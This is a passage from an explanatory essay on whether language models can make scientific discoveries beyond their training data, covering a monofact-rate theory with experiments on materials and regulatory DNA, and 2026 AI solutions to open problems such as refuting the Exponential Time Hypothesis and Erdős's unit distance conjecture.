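General relativity is a single, extreme case. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) study smaller, countable discoveries in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They define a *discovery* as a true statement absent from the training data, and ask what property of the data determines how often a model produces one.

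Their answer is the share of facts that appear exactly once, which they call the *monofact rate*. If n(s) is the number of times statement s occurs in a training set of N documents, each containing one statement, the rate is:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\left|\{s : n(s) = 1\}\right|}{N}$$

This share estimates how much remains unseen, as in Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays. Suppose a naturalist catches ten butterflies: five of one species, two of another and one each of three more. The monofact rate is 3/10, so the next butterfly has roughly a 30% chance of belonging to a new species.

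Uzunoglu and colleagues build on Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the birthday argument, which assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and that nearly all are false. Under these assumptions, a model has almost no chance of making a discovery. The assumptions are reasonable for birthdays but not for science, where existing knowledge makes some guesses much better than others.

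#### The frontier and the exchange rate

Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore divide unseen statements into two groups. The *frontier* contains plausible conjectures, each of which has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data. Everything else is almost certainly false. A model that writes statements from the frontier will produce some discoveries and some falsehoods, and the expected ratio between them has limits:

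$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{falsehoods on the frontier}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$$

Each conjecture has a probability of truth between α and β, so the weighted average of these probabilities is also in that range, however the model weights the conjectures. On average, the model will produce one discovery per falsehood if every conjecture has an even chance of being true, and one per nine falsehoods if each has a 10% chance. More probable conjectures improve the ratio but make the discoveries less surprising.

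The ratio describes the model's output before it is checked. A verifier can discard the falsehoods, though the effort this takes depends on the field. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, while checking a new theory of gravity required an expedition to photograph an eclipse.

#### The two bounds

The same set-up gives a floor and a ceiling for D, the expected probability that a model's output is a discovery:

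$$D \;\ge\; \alpha(1-\rho)\left(\hat{\mu} - \mathrm{CE} - \frac{3e^{-m}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

$$D \;\le\; \beta\left(\hat{\mu} + \mathrm{CE} + \sqrt{\frac{3\ln(3/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

Here ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. CE is the model's calibration error, or how far its probabilities are from the source's after averaging over groups of statements. The number m is larger when true statements are rarer outside the frontier. Each bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The theorems also assume that no group contains both frontier statements and statements the model has seen.

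With plenty of data and a well-calibrated model, only the first term in each bracket matters. Suppose 20% of the facts occur once, conjectures on the frontier have a 10% to 50% chance of being true, and half of the model's new statements fall outside the frontier. Then 1% to 10% of the model's output should be discoveries.

The theory counts a statement as true only if the source of the training data gives it a probability above zero. The upper bound therefore covers only discoveries that the same source could have produced in further documents. General relativity, for example, would count only if Einstein's 1915 papers came from the same source as the physics of 1911. The theory describes how a model fills gaps in a sample and does not address whether it can surpass the people who supplied the sample.

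The bound also constrains only models that stay close to their source's probabilities. A low temperature or reinforcement learning can move a model far from them. This increases CE and raises the upper bound, possibly so far that it no longer constrains the model.

#### Predicting new materials

Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to test whether more facts seen once lead to more discoveries. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a database of materials and their properties. The test used formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 copy. The model had to write the exact formula from a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of the crystal that did not identify its atoms.

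The researchers counted a *chemical system* (a set of elements, such as iron and oxygen) as a monofact if it occurred in only one training example. They built training sets of equal size in which the share of monofact examples ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They trained each model on 10,000 examples, then on another 4,000 that included reasoning written by Claude Opus 5.

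Discoveries increased with the monofact rate for both models, with one attempt and with 16. These are results for gpt-oss-20b with 16 attempts per material:

| Share of examples whose system occurs once | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the crystal description | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without it | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The crystal description is a substantial hint that a chemist looking for an unknown material would not have. Without it, the model found about a quarter to a third fewer materials. But the gain from a higher monofact rate was almost the same, 6.7 points instead of 6.5, so the hint does not explain the trend. Most of the gain came in the upper half of the range.

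A formula can also be new to the database but already known to science, so the base models' training text might have included it. Both models' knowledge cutoffs were in mid-2024, and before fine-tuning both assigned lower probability to the test materials' structure files than to those of the training materials. Any remaining leak should have helped the models equally at every monofact rate.

#### Predicting changes to DNA

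The second experiment used regulatory DNA, which controls how active genes are. Given a sequence of 200 bases and the desired changes in activity in three kinds of human cell, each model had to name the single edit that would produce them. Uzunoglu and colleagues counted a sequence as a monofact if no other training example overlapped with it on more than 150 bases. They trained the models on 20,000 examples, then on 4,000 with written reasoning. Again, both models made steadily more discoveries as the monofact rate rose, whether they had one attempt or 16.

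In both experiments, a model succeeded only if it reproduced the recorded answer. A different formula or edit that also met the request would have counted as a failure, so the scores may understate how many useful proposals the models made. But each task had a fixed form, and the prompt supplied much of the specification. The models had to apply patterns from their training data to new cases, and no task required a new premise of the kind Zahavy has in mind.

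#### Whether the theory explains the trend

In the materials task, a training set with more monofacts usually covers more chemical systems, so Uzunoglu and colleagues also tested the effect of monofacts with the number of systems held fixed. They drew 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 systems each time and varied only the share of examples whose system occurred once, from 0% to 40%. Discoveries still increased with that share. More reasoning before each answer raised the scores but did not remove the trend.

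Repeating training examples did remove the effect. When the model was trained on the second set of examples three or five times, its calibration error grew with the monofact rate, and discoveries stayed roughly flat. This agrees with the lower bound, which includes calibration error as a subtracted term. It also suggests a problem for vintage models, whose developers have little text and may have to repeat it. TypewriterLM, for example, was trained on its text about 2.6 times over.

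The evidence for the theory's mechanism is mixed. On new examples from the same 2024 copy of the database, the model wrote more unseen formulas as the monofact rate rose, and both discoveries and falsehoods increased, as the theory predicts. On the 2025 materials, however, 98% to 99% of its output was unseen at every monofact rate, and a higher rate produced more discoveries but fewer falsehoods. Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that these materials contain a different mix of elements, so the theorem about missing probability need not apply to them.

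But the main experiment used the 2025 materials, so its trend must have at least one other cause. Perhaps a model that sees several materials from one system can fit them by learning about that system, while one that sees each system only once has to learn rules that hold across systems. In the tests with mixed data, adding DNA examples with a high monofact rate to the materials examples generally improved scores on materials, though unevenly. Training on DNA alone gave much lower scores, and the monofact rate then made no difference.

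## What AI solutions to open problems show

Open problems are a natural test of whether a model can go beyond its training text, because nobody has written down the answers. Developers can use this test on their most capable models, since it doesn't require keeping later text out of the training data. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems, including some that specialists had worked on for decades.

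An AI solution shows that a model went beyond human text only if the problem was still open. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Within days, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of these problems, pointed out that the model had only found solutions in published papers (Live in the Future, 2026).

On a single day in October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to at least 372 open problems. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, the company had tried about 4,000 problems and used roughly three hours of computing for each one solved. A success rate of about 9% means that these were not flukes picked from millions of attempts. The rate doesn't show where the solutions came from, but looking at individual cases can help.

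### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of rules about n true-or-false variables. Each rule names at most three variables, for example "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and the task is to find out whether any assignment of values obeys all the rules. Trying every assignment takes about 2ⁿ steps. Better algorithms take fewer, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured a limit. Their *Exponential Time Hypothesis* is that, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem in about 2^(εn) steps.

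In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by an internal model, that disproves this. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as:

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n \,/\, \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The O stands for an unstated constant factor. The exponent is n times a fraction that shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the fraction eventually falls below any chosen ε. If the constant is 1, the fraction is about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.63 for a trillion.

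It falls so slowly that an older, weaker conjecture survives. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, rules out only running times such as 2^(n^0.99). Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents.

#### How the algorithms work

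In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) explain one version of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example. The algorithm counts the assignments that obey every rule. The example has three variables and the rules "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", which five of the eight assignments obey. If the rules had no variable in common, the algorithm could count the possibilities for each rule separately and multiply, which saves a great deal of time on large problems. It can't do that here because both rules contain x₂.

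The algorithm therefore replaces x₂ in the second rule with the blend (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is a number it can vary. It writes each rule as a polynomial that equals 1 if an assignment satisfies the rule and 0 if not, then sums the product of the two polynomials over all eight assignments. The total is 5 − 2T. At T = 1, the second rule contains only x₃, so the problem splits. Three of the four settings of x₁ and x₂ satisfy the first rule and one of the two settings of x₃ satisfies the second, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. The total changes linearly with T, with a slope of −2, so at T = 0 it is 3 + 2 = 5, which is the true count.

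In a large problem the line becomes a curve of high degree, so the algorithm needs more values of T, or more rates of change at each value. The variables also never split completely, so the groups have to share a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the algorithm has to try every combination of these. Smaller groups require more summaries, and using fewer summaries requires more rates of change. The hardest part of the proof is a construction that keeps all of these quantities low at once.

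Many parts of the proof were already in the literature. Computer scientists have used polynomial identities to count since the 1970s. The proof also uses error-correcting codes, a standard method of reconstructing curves, and *sparsification*, a 2001 technique for breaking a problem into many problems with fewer rules. Blending the variables and balancing the amounts of computation required turned these parts into a disproof.

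Anthropic's algorithm starts from a network in which every node holds a table of numbers and every pair of nodes is connected. It rewrites the conditions that connect the tables as a sum of positive and negative terms, each of which takes little computation when evaluated in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, tested whether the algorithm was an old method in another form. He defined a general class of algorithms that work the same way and compared it with two standard approaches, both of which are special cases of it. The new class had no advantage with three tables. With four tables, where each pair shares a string with N possible values, both standard approaches need at least N⁴ steps, while the new class needs about N^3.93. The N^3.93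 figure depends on recent bounds for matrix multiplication from two preprints. If those bounds hold, the algorithm contains something that neither standard approach had.

Neither algorithm is useful in practice. Majdoddin calculates that Anthropic's bound beats the best earlier algorithms only for 3-SAT problems with more than 2^33858 rules, even in the favourable case of one rule per variable. Working with Claude models, he reduced this threshold to about 2^420, which is still far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The result is still better than anything in the training text as a statement about how running times grow.

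#### The human share

People supplied the hypothesis, the earlier techniques and the decision to try. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI's model found its own proof on the same day, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* ("Artificial intelligence has overturned a famous hypothesis. Mathematicians are clutching their heads"). Three scientists then spent ten days making OpenAI's proof readable. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that other researchers had posted simpler proofs within days of publication.

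If finding the result had required a very lucky sample, two separately trained models would be unlikely to have found it on the same day. The result was probably within reach of any system with enough knowledge of the literature and enough time to reason.

### Unit distances in the plane

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if it is scaled correctly. In a 100 by 100 grid of points with neighbours one unit apart, 19,800 pairs are at distance 1, but 56,248 are at distance 5, because 3² + 4² = 5² allows diagonal pairs as well as horizontal and vertical ones. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five puts those 56,248 pairs one unit apart. Larger grids have distances that occur in even more directions.

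Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this. Specifically, he proposed that for every δ above zero, the largest possible number of unit distances grows more slowly than n^(1+δ). In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding a family of arrangements that exceeds the limit. The coordinates of its points solve particular equations from algebraic number theory, the study of number systems larger than the ordinary fractions. *AI Disproves 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture* reports that the proof came from one prompt, a machine-written restatement of Erdős's question.

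The mathematicians who examined the proof were impressed but found its methods familiar. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the tools were not novel, although their use on this problem appears to be. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said the model "just executed like an amazing mathematician" and had not invented anything fundamentally new.

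At least one mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, had come close to the solution. In a passage from OpenAI's companion paper that a reader quotes on vzocca's blog, he recalls trying to build a counterexample from number systems of bounded degree, where the degree measures how far a system extends the fractions. He thought of letting the degree grow, but considered that a "very scary dynamic" which often fails. According to the reader, the AI's proof does let the degree grow. If so, the model carried through an approach that an expert had thought of and given up.

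Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard told Scientific American that people had probably made little progress on the conjecture because they believed it was true. The same may apply to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most researchers accepted. Ryan Williams of MIT, who was well known for doubting it, told AFP that he felt vindicated, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). A model that looks for counterexamples as readily as for proofs has an advantage on such problems, even if its ideas are no better than those of researchers.

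People also worked on the proof afterwards. Bloom wrote that humans still play a vital role in digesting and improving it, and other experts told Scientific American that it would have been less convincing without that human work. But the model produced the central construction from a single prompt, so no one guided it step by step.

### Elliptic curves of high rank

A discovery can be new even if the method is not. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The line that touches the curve at that point meets it again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating the construction gives infinitely many more. The *rank* of a curve is the number of independent starting points needed to generate its fractional solutions in this way, apart from a finite number of exceptions. This curve has rank 1,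 and nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit.

Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. They used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026). Broadly, the technique starts with a family of curves that all have high rank and searches it for members with even higher rank.

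The new curves were absent from the training text, and a computer can check their points, so they count as discoveries. But people supplied the method, and a conventional program using the same method and enough computing power might have found the same curves. The curves are therefore weak evidence about what a language model learned from text. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is stronger evidence because the model also had to find the approach.

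### When people already had the result

People may already know an answer that appears in no published text. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

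Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), he thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot access them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

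If Anthropic is right on both points, the agents found the system independently, and their finding went beyond their training text but not beyond what people already knew. Mestre's suspicion about human guidance could also be correct, since someone could have pointed the agents towards a promising part of the databases without having seen the Copenhagen work. The complete prompts and search records would help settle whether anyone did. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do, so it was too early to judge the finding's importance.

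Credit for a more famous result is also disputed. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time in three dimensions. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians. One of them, Tristan Buckmaster, gave an account of how OpenAI's work began, which the company denies, according to The Next Web. He and Levent Alpoge had been working on related problems and published their own computer-checked proofs. Checking a proof by computer can establish that the theorem is true, but not who thought of it first or what they had seen.

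### New combinations or new ideas

Many mathematicians think, roughly, that these results show AI systems are very good at combining known methods but have yet to produce a new idea. Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* reports their complaint that OpenAI's hundreds of papers contain no surprising ideas or new lines of inquiry. Luis Martínez-Zoroa, an expert on the Navier–Stokes problem, described the 166-page paper on it as "a bit of a Frankenstein of different parts of research".

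Combining known methods may have worked so often because some problems seem harder than they are. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, quoted in a Scientific American article about an OpenAI proof that got a little more out of methods people had already tried, thinks a reputation for difficulty keeps experts and students away from a problem. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

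This fits the unit distance conjecture better than it fits the Unique Games Conjecture, which many people had worked on for years. The Unique Games Conjecture is that, given a system of simple equations in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations, finding an assignment that satisfies even 1% of them is as hard as the hardest problems in the class NP. OpenAI's October release included a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, told Aaronson that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness".

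Moshkovitz's reaction is the best evidence here for a new idea, because she knows the literature and had her own expectations of what a proof would look like. After studying the proof closely, she described the innovation as a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is an old error-correcting code, so a critic could call even this a combination of known parts, and in a sense would be right. Whether a result is only a combination of known parts always depends on what counts as a part.

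Almost no human discovery would pass the stricter test if every ingredient had to be new. When Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, he relied on Kenneth Ribet's proof that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, and on decades of work by others. If the test requires only one important ingredient that specialists had not seen, both Wiles's proof and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture pass. A test that Wiles's proof passes and every AI proof fails would have to judge something other than the ingredients.

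Mathematicians sometimes introduce a concept that opens a new field, as they did with imaginary numbers in the 16th century. None of the AI results described here has done this, but most have been public for only a few months, and people took centuries to find the main uses of imaginary numbers. Solving someone else's problem is also a poor test of the ability to invent concepts, because the person who posed the problem had already chosen them.

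Some of the disappointment is instead about explanation. Impagliazzo told AFP that a human who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind the solution, which is often more valuable than the solution itself. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help. This is a serious fault in a mathematical paper, but a badly explained idea can still be original.

### Crediting pretraining, later training or search

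These results show that systems built on pretrained language models can produce correct work that goes beyond what humans have published. Sutton's June 2026 statement that generative AI cannot make real discoveries is false of such systems. The results do not show that pretraining alone could have produced this work, because the models also had later training and long periods of reasoning, and in some cases hundreds or thousands of agents worked together.

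How much a model searches can decide what it finds, even when its weights stay the same. Anthropic describes how an employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. When he asked it to try again, adding mostly encouragement, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. This second session led to a new lower bound related to the hypothesis, a result the model would have seemed incapable of if judged only on the first session.

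Comparing successive models does not show which training stage is responsible either. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an AI proof that completes a theorem he partly proved in 2016. The theorem concerns how fast the chance of winning every copy of a game falls as more copies are played at once, when the players share quantum entanglement. He writes that the proof starts where his paper left off and gets past the limits of his strategy. A month earlier, he had tried GPT-5.5 on the same problem, and it made little progress. But the later model may have had better pretraining, better reinforcement learning or more time to think, and we can't tell from his experience which of these explains the improvement.

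A more informative comparison would test the base model and the final model made from it on the same open problems, chosen at random before either model has tried them. If the test used only the 372 problems that OpenAI's model solved, the final model would automatically score 100%. With 400 problems drawn at random from the original 4,000, it should solve about 37 on its first attempt.

Both models should then have the same number of attempts. A second comparison should give them the same total number of tokens, since a model trained to reason writes much more per attempt. The base model would need a prompt suited to it, such as the opening of a research paper followed by a precise statement of the theorem. A proof checker should judge complete proofs, to rule out lucky guesses. If another AI translates the proofs into the checker's language, the researchers would have to check that it doesn't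 fill in missing steps. A third set of runs, with the final model limited to one short attempt, would show how much of its success depends on search.

If the base model solved most of the same problems within, say, 256 attempts, much of the ability would have come from pretraining, and later training would mainly have sharpened it. If the base model failed all 9,472 attempts at the 37 problems, its average success rate would almost certainly be below about 0.03% per attempt, which would be strong evidence of expansion. At three hours per attempt, making 256 attempts at each of 400 problems would take more than 300,000 hours of computing for each model.
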